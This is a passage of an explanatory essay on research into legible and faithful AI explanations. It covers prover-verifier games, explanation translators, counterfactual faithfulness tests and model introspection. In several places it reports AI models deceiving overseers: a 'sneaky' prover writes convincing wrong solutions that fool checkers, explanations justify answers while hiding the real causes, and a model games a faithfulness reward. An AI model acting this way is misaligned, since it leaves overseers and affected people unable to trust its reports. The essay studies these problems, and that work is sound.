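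The size of the verifier mattered too. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool from round to round. Other training settings might have fixed these problems, but it makes sense that a checker should be able to follow a clear explanation but not an unclear one.

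### What human checkers could follow

Kirchner and colleagues tested legibility by giving 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They compared three models: the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations; the same model after training only for correct answers; and the helpful prover.

Training for correct answers alone gave the highest accuracy, but the solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The reward did not depend on whether anyone could read them. The checkers took longer and, according to OpenAI's summary, made nearly twice as many errors as they did on the less heavily trained model's solutions. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct.

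Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and about 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness, a legibility tax of 20 points. OpenAI says the helpful prover achieved half of the possible improvement, which would mean the starting model was right about 40 per cent of the time.

Whether legibility is worth losing 20 points of accuracy depends on how much better people get at checking. Suppose checkers misjudge 15 per cent of the helpful prover's solutions and 30 per cent of the other model's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. Out of 100 problems, they accept 51 right answers and 6 wrong ones from the helpful prover, and 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones from the other model. With these invented error rates, legibility makes checking easier but leaves the user slightly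 worse off. Legibility would be worth more if the loss of accuracy were smaller, or if the model might be trying to mislead the user, which would make its wrong answers unusually convincing.

The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. In a pilot, people's accuracy in judging the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round, which suggests that errors hidden from a small model are also hidden from people. But the pilot had only ten checkers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. In the same pilot, legibility did not improve significantly when the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for convincing the verifier.

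The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, which are now far behind the best, and only one set of easy problems. Kirchner and colleagues add that the method suits only tasks where someone can put the justification into words. Their counterexample is recognising a face, which Polanyi also used.

### The tax on other tasks

To follow an explanation, a reader must first know the language it is written in. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found that models often reasoned in English or Chinese even when told to use another language. Starting a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language raised the share of reasoning in that language from 46 to 98 per cent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. However, accuracy fell from 26 to 17 per cent. On much easier problems, the same model's accuracy rose slightly,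 from 70.2 to 71.7 per cent, so the effect on accuracy seems to depend on how hard the model finds the task.

Rewarding a model for keeping to one language during training can make its explanations easier to check, but it can also lower accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced an early open reasoning model, tested this reward on a smaller model. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward made a small multilingual model more accurate, but it then answered every question in English.

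Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the reasoning people find clearest is also best for training models. They trained four small models on questions about which events overlapped in time, using four kinds of worked reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own text, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short correct derivations produced by a program. DeepSeek-R1's text gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. But 100 people, 25 for each kind of reasoning, rated that text the hardest to follow and the short derivations the best overall, although the derivations were among the worst for training.

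These ratings measure how clear the reasoning seemed, not whether people could find mistakes in it. Still, they suggest that useful reasoning and good explanations are different kinds of text. Long passages that try an idea, drop it and try another may help a model learn to solve problems, but a reader wants only the steps that led to the answer.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off the reasoning of 12 open models at many points and asked two much weaker models to finish each problem from there. If the weaker models often succeed, the reasoning must contain steps they can use. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81 per cent of the problems correctly but came eleventh for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking came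 first for usefulness and third for accuracy, with 70 per cent, so a model can be among the best at both, at least within this group.

On mathematics problems, weak models were better at spotting wrong solutions when the reasoning had a high usefulness score. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough science to check the facts. No people took part in the study. The 12 models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the study can't show that better accuracy causes worse legibility.

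It also leaves open what would happen if developers trained directly for usefulness. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a reward for this. The training program cuts off the model's reasoning at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through, and gives a bonus if another model can continue from there to the right answer. Roytburg and colleagues report that this method made models more capable, but nobody has shown that it made their reasoning more legible. If it does both, greater legibility would come with a gain in capability on that task rather than a loss.

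### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overstated the tax, because the model's working also had to serve as the reader's explanation. They suggested training one model to solve problems in whatever way worked best, and another to make that working legible. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026.

The researchers first trained a model, the solver, only to produce correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution, which must end with the solver's answer. The translator plays the game against a small verifier. The translator's sneaky counterpart is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

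In one of their examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total.

Before training, the solver model calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and gave 126 as the answer, leaving out yesterday's books. After training, it included the step 42 + 126 = 168 and answered 168.

**Translator.** Before the game, the translator rewrote this correctly under five headings, two of which only restated the question. After eight rounds, it needed just two steps:

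- Yesterday: 42 books.
- Today: 3 × 42 = 126 books.
- Answer: 168.

The final version is shorter, but it leaves out the addition. The sneaky translator's solution after eight rounds has the same two correct steps and ends with 126. Neither solution includes the addition that would show which answer is right. A reader can easily add 42 and 126 herself, but on a harder problem the missing step might be the one she most needs to see.

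Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's instructions include the solver's answer and tell it to finish with that answer. It did so 99.8 per cent of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This is a modest achievement, because a translator that wrote a page of nonsense and then copied the answer would have scored 57.0 per cent.

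The experiment therefore depends on whether the translations are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better organised, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They did not test whether people could judge the translations more accurately, and they give no figures for the verifier's accuracy.

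The 22.3 per cent for the ordinary game also probably exaggerates the benefit of the split. Kim and Lee had to rebuild that game with different models and settings, and their version lost about 35 points to the solver, compared with 20 in the original. They acknowledge that its prover could not do rough working before writing its solution, which could be a main cause of the loss. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover do private working too. Their models were also small and old, with versions of Llama 2, from 2023, as the solver and translator.

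The solver made mistakes on 43 per cent of the problems in this test. The translator must still end with the solver's answer, so for those problems it has to write a solution that leads to a false answer. Kim and Lee's reward penalises it for making such a solution convincing. If this works, the translation of a wrong answer should contain a visible gap or error, so the reader can reject it. The most useful next test would be to count how often people catch these errors.

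### Justifying an answer without describing how the model found it

Even a perfect translator could write text that justifies the solver's answer without describing how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, a much weaker condition than naming the factors that drove the decision. The solver might have guessed 168, or remembered it from a similar problem, and the translator could still write out the correct sum.

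A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before, whether its author found it by insight or by trial and error. Kirchner and colleagues similarly say that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the model reasoned. They think correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

The same is true of computer code, as long as engineers run the version they checked. If a translator turns an unreadable program into a readable one, but engineers keep running the old program and use the readable one only as an explanation, the two may disagree on some input that nobody tried, as a network and a tree extracted from it can.

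A loan decision fails the test for two reasons. First, one applicant may repay while another with an identical file defaults, so the same argument for refusal will accompany both right and wrong decisions. A verifier then can't accept all the right ones and reject all the wrong ones, as completeness and soundness require. Second, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has no right answers to train on for those applicants.

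The other reason is that the applicant wants to know what counted against her. Suppose the network refused her mainly because of her postcode. A translator that receives only her file and the decision can write three accurate sentences about her debts without knowing why the network refused her. A regulator who checked a thousand such letters would find every statement accurate but no sign that postcodes had affected the decisions.

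Medicine has cases of both kinds. If a network reports a broken wrist and its explanation points to the fracture line on the X-ray, a doctor can look for herself, and how the network found the fracture doesn't matter to the patient. A prediction about how an illness will develop is more like the loan. The Pittsburgh networks probably rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of their asthma. A translator asked to justify one of those ratings could have mentioned the patient's youth and normal blood pressure, which would have been true and reassuring but would have hidden the error that the readable rule exposed.

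## Can training make explanations true to the model?

To reward a model for naming the factor that drove its decision, a trainer has to know what that factor was. The trainer can look up the answer to a sum because it is the same for every model, but the right answer to "Why did you refuse this loan?" depends on which model made the decision. Suppose two banks' networks refuse the same applicant, the first because of her debts and the second because of her postcode. A letter giving her debts as the reason would be true only if it came from the first bank.

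Training changes a model's weights, so an explanation that was faithful when the trainer wrote it down may be false a thousand steps later. A trainer therefore can't collect faithful explanations once and reuse them for every model, as they could with human-written reasons like those in e-SNLI.

### Changing one factor

Researchers check whether an explanation is faithful mainly with the counterfactual test. They change one factor in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and must decide whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses being helpful. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly"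 stayed late. If the model now chooses taking credit, the added word caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed. A faithful explanation of the new answer must therefore mention the secrecy, so one that mentions only Jordan's ambition is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

An explanation can also fail by naming a factor that made no difference. To catch both kinds of failure, researchers can calculate the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose they make 100 insertions, and 50 of them change the decision. If the explanations mention 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, the correlation is

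(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6.

A model that mentions every insertion scores zero, and so does one that never mentions any.

The test misses the influence of two factors when either one is enough to decide the outcome. If an applicant has both a recent default and too much debt, she would still be refused if either one were removed, so a test that changes one factor at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

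### Reasons chosen by the researchers

One way to know a model's reasons is to train them into it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, a computer drew five random weights from −100 to +100, one for each attribute of the options, such as a flat's size or ceiling height. The weights determined which of two options the character would choose. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character, without showing them the weights.

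Both models learned to choose as the characters would. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the random ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They then compared its reports with the weights fitted to its choices, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people. The correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

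Common sense can't explain these results, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Reports from the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't infer their weights from their earlier choices, because each conversation started afresh.

In the explanation training that followed, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The average correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

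The training also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that nobody had instilled. When the models chose for new characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, the correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more relevant to a bank, whose network would have learned its weights from past loans. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that makes sensible choices can report sensible weights without access to how it chose. Part of the gain could also come from learning to use the scale, for example by giving price a negative weight. The main results don't show whether the models still chose as well after the explanation training.

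GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the test with instilled weights on two newer families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. This is only a partial replication, since it shares an author with the original and leaves out the explanation training. Qwen3 models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose by the instilled weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report those weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, so they tended to be the reverse of what the models did. Of the two Gemma-4 models tested, only the larger, with 31 billion parameters, reported its weights accurately, and only in some training runs.

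Even the largest Qwen3 model learned to follow the instilled weights long before it could describe how it chose. After 1,000 training steps in the main experiment, its choices already correlated 0.82 with those weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained on reports.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for the reason by removing the effects of fine-tuning layer by layer. In the version that reported accurately, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that the network's existing machinery for putting things into words can use information only if it arrives early enough. A further experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its weights after ordinary fine-tuning, but it did markedly better when the researchers trained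 only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. A developer might therefore get more faithful explanations by choosing which layers to train, without rewarding explanations.

Atkinson and colleagues also measured how much a model uses the same parts of its network to choose and to report. They compared 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, with only one model in each pair giving accurate reports. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. This test would be valuable for decisions whose real reasons nobody knows, because it doesn't require checking the reports. However, the two groups' scores overlap, so a bank can't yet use the test to determine whether its own model's reports are accurate.

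### A copy that explains the original

Instead of choosing a model's reasons, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used tools for inspecting networks to find out what was happening inside. They first released this work in November 2025. The tools supplied the right answers to three types of question:

- **What does a direction inside the model stand for?** If the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" all activate it, a good answer is "city names".
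- **What would happen if someone replaced some of the model's internal values?** A model completing "Paris is the capital of" might switch from France to Italy if it received values from a sentence about Rome.
- **What would happen without a hint?** The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and checked whether removing it changed the answer.

They then trained a separate model, the explainer, to answer each type of question, leaving the original model unchanged. Some explainers started as copies of the original model, and others started as different models.

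| Question | Model to explain | Score of its trained copy | Score of a trained model from another family | Score without explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a direction | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of replacing internal values | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The top row shows a language model's ratings, out of 100, of how well each description matched a reference description. The other rows show the percentage of predictions that were exactly right. Before training, Qwen3 predicted in only 8.6 per cent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. This error resembles that of the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had affected them.

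A trained copy did better than a model from another family on all three questions, and it needed less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training examples, the copy of Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score for describing directions, while Qwen3 reached 35 per cent of its own, lower final score. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, meaning that they can get information about themselves more easily than an outsider can.

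However, two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its directions as well as its own copy did. An earlier version scored 77.0, and a version trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. A much larger Llama model scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 after the researchers taught it to translate the smaller model's internal values into its own. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal values, and a model can benefit even when it is explaining another model. Other evidence is divided. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

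If a bank leaves its original network unchanged, explanation training can't make the network's decisions less accurate. Kim and Lee protected accuracy similarly by training a translator and leaving the solver alone. But a copy is a separate model, so if the bank retrains its network on new loans, the copy may keep explaining the old one. Li and colleagues trained the explainers for each type of question separately, so their results don't show that learning to answer one type helps with another.

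### Finding the word that mattered

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, derived correct explanations from a model's behaviour alone. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much less likely the model became to give its original answer. If a model gives a 90 per cent probability that "I hate waking up early" is negative, but only 40 per cent when "hate" is blanked out, the influence of "hate" is 50 percentage points. They treated the word with the most influence as the correct explanation.

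The researchers trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain their answers in three ways. A model had to name the most important word, blank it out, or change one word so that its own answer would flip. The tasks were judging whether a tweet was positive or negative, deciding how two sentences were related, and sorting news stories by topic.

An explanation passed the test if making the change it implied flipped the model's answer. On tweets, training raised the larger model's pass rate for naming words from 14.0 to 25.5 per cent. Few one-word explanations could have passed, because before training, removing even the most influential word flipped only about 30 per cent of the answers. The pass rate for changing a word rose from 30.3 to 59.5 per cent. As a control, Doi and colleagues trained models on the correct answers to the tasks instead of on explanations, which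 brought little or no improvement in most cases. But explanation training didn't always help. On the sentence pairs, the larger model's pass rate for changing a word fell from 24.3 to 19.2 per cent.

Naming the important word was the only style of explanation that transferred reliably to new tasks, and the gains were small. After training on tweets, the larger model's pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news stories. Training in one style often improved the others on the same task. For example, a model trained to name the important word also became better at blanking it out.

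Doi and colleagues also published the models' accuracy before and after training, so we can check for an equivalent of the legibility tax. The last column gives the range across the three styles.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after explanation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 7B | 73.7% | 70.0% to 80.4% |
| Tweets | 13B | 71.2% | 77.3% to 79.5% |
| Sentence pairs | 7B | 76.0% | 68.5% to 74.0% |
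| Sentence pairs | 13B | 81.4% | 65.3% to 70.3% |
| News stories | 7B | 75.0% | 53.2% to 74.3% |
| News stories | 13B | 81.5% | 59.7% to 81.8% |

The researchers report no significant drop in accuracy. This seems inconsistent with the larger model's results on sentence pairs, where it lost at least 11 points in every style. On tweets, the same model became more accurate. The losses may be avoidable, because the new examples rewarded only explanations and the models may have lost some of their ability to do the task. Models trained on the correct answers reached about 90 per cent on all three tasks, so an obvious next experiment would be to train on answers and explanations together.

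The drops in accuracy also make the gains in faithfulness harder to interpret. A model that has become less confident in its answers will change them more easily when a word is removed. Some explanations may therefore have passed the faithfulness test because the model's decisions had become less stable, even if it was no better at picking the important word.

### Rewarding the right mentions

Cheah and colleagues used the counterfactual test as a training reward. The model answers a question with and without an insertion, then explains the answer it gave with the insertion. It gets 1 point if it mentions an insertion that changed its answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that never mentioned insertions would get only half the points.

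The researchers inserted either a single, fairly neutral word, such as "secretly", or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, on one type of insertion at a time. The table shows the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

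| Model | Type of insertion | Familiar tasks, before and after training | New tasks, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Single word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Training worked well on questions like those the models were trained on. On new tasks, only Qwen3's explanations of opinions were strongly faithful. If a model leaves out insertions that mattered at the same rate as it mentions ones that didn't, a correlation of 0.69 means that it mentions about 85 per cent of those that mattered and 15 per cent of those that didn't. For a correlation of 0.09, the figures are about 55 and 45 per cent, which is little better than chance.

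A shortcut could explain why opinions transferred better than single words. Each opinion recommends a wrong answer, and the model can see its own answer when it writes the explanation. The opinion probably changed the answer if the two match, and probably didn't otherwise. A model could score well by mentioning the teacher whenever it agreed with the teacher, and an outsider could follow the same rule without knowing anything about the model. The rule doesn't work for single words such as "secretly", because they don't recommend an answer.

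Skill with one type of insertion also hardly carried over to the other. Cheah and colleagues point to a correlation of 0.18 for Llama as a sign of some transfer, but the paper's text and results table differ on which type that model was trained on.

An explanation can also earn the reward by mentioning a word without saying that it affected the answer. In one example, inserting the word "tutorially" into an answer option made Llama switch to another option. After training, Llama's explanation included the word in a remark about directions that need not be "organized in a tutorially fashion". The explanation didn't connect the word with the switch, but it earned the full reward. A letter explaining a loan decision would pass a similar check if it mentioned the applicant's postcode only in her address.

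In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models improved at this, but when they later explained their decisions, they still didn't mention the insertions that had mattered. Teaching a model to detect what influenced it therefore may not make its explanations faithful.

The method doesn't fully solve the problem of right answers that change during training. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered, and they didn't update the records, so some explanations may have been accurate for the original model but not for the trained one. They also didn't measure whether training made the models worse at the tasks.

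### People and models on the same measure

Plunkett and colleagues compared their trained models with the people in Morris and colleagues' study, and suggested that the models and people can report their weights about equally well. The table adds the largest Qwen3 model after 3,000 training steps.

| Decision-maker | Source of the weights | Correlation without explanation training | Correlation with explanation training |
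|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes | Their own | 0.80 and 0.86 | Not tested |
| People choosing films | Their own | 0.57 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | Instilled | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instilled | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Its own | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instilled | 0.83 | Not tested |

On these figures, the trained GPT models fall between people choosing films and people choosing homes, but the comparison is loose. People were reporting preferences they already had, while most of the model results concern random preferences the models had recently been trained to have. People had to keep track of nine attributes and the models only five, but about half the people choosing homes had only one attribute to report, whereas the random preferences usually gave all five some importance.

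The human and GPT figures are also calculated differently. The human figures are averages of one correlation per person, while the GPT figures pool the attributes of all the characters. Plunkett and colleagues also averaged ten reports for each character, which reduces random error. The Qwen3 figure is an average over characters, which is closer to the human calculation. However, the researchers chose that model's training settings from 15 candidates partly because those settings produced accurate reports.

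The models in the table are also much weaker than the best ones of 2026. The Qwen3 and Gemma-4 results give some reason to expect larger models to do better, but nobody has published the same test on the most advanced models. The table supports only the narrower claim that some networks can describe simple weighted choices roughly as well as people can. A loan officer's ability to give reasons therefore doesn't by itself place him above every network on the interpretability axis.

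### Accurate reports for the wrong reasons

A model can learn what explanations usually sound like without learning anything about itself, a problem Nisbett and Wilson also raised about people. For example, anyone can guess that "hate" matters in a tweet about waking up early, so a model that names the word may also be guessing. Random weights rule out this kind of guessing, but they don't show how the model produces its report.

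Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing, but point out that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this too. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have taught a model to prefer low ceilings and, separately, to report that Macbeth prefers them.

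Singh and colleagues re-examined other experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal values. A simple classifier that received only the input text predicted the labels equally well, so the models' success didn't require access to their internal values.

How a model produces its report affects when an applicant can rely on it. Suppose the bank's model stores the fact that it gives postcodes little weight, and a later update makes postcodes important. If the model reports the stored fact, it will still report that her postcode mattered little. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this kind of disconnection "causal bypass", and found that ordinary training on correct reports produced it. Changing the model's internal state during training,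 so that the correct report changed as well, fixed the problem in a simple test setting.

### Factors nobody thought to test

A trainer can reward a model for mentioning a teacher's opinion only if the trainer has thought to vary that opinion, and real decisions can depend on stranger things. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to search for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' requests, and to find its causes by editing the requests. In one case, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. A bank would be unlikely to think of testing for a similar effect in a loan application.

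Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on thousands of such experiments. The models learned to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and this skill carried over to requests from a different source and to questions with planted hints. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. Those explanations would be more useful because they might name a cause that nobody had suspected, whereas anyone with access to the model can answer a yes-or-no question by making the edit.

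Tests with planted hints can also make a training method look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues report that a method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint, but only 2 points in a more general test on benchmark questions.

### Training that comes afterwards

Developers keep training models to improve their performance, which could undo the gains from explanation training. None of these studies tested for this, but the Qwen3 experiments give some reason for concern. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model reported their weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training the models only to make the right choices soon made their reports much worse, and only the largest model's reports began to recover. The choices improved throughout, so a developer who monitored only accuracy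 would have missed the decline in the reports.

Rewarding faithful reasoning at every stage may not be safe either. Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers advise against training the most advanced models directly on their chain of thought, because this could teach the models to deceive. Plunkett and colleagues hope that training a model to describe its decisions would make its reasoning more faithful without that risk, but they haven't tested this. A bank would therefore need to repeat the counterfactual tests, including the one with a different postcode, every time it updates its network.
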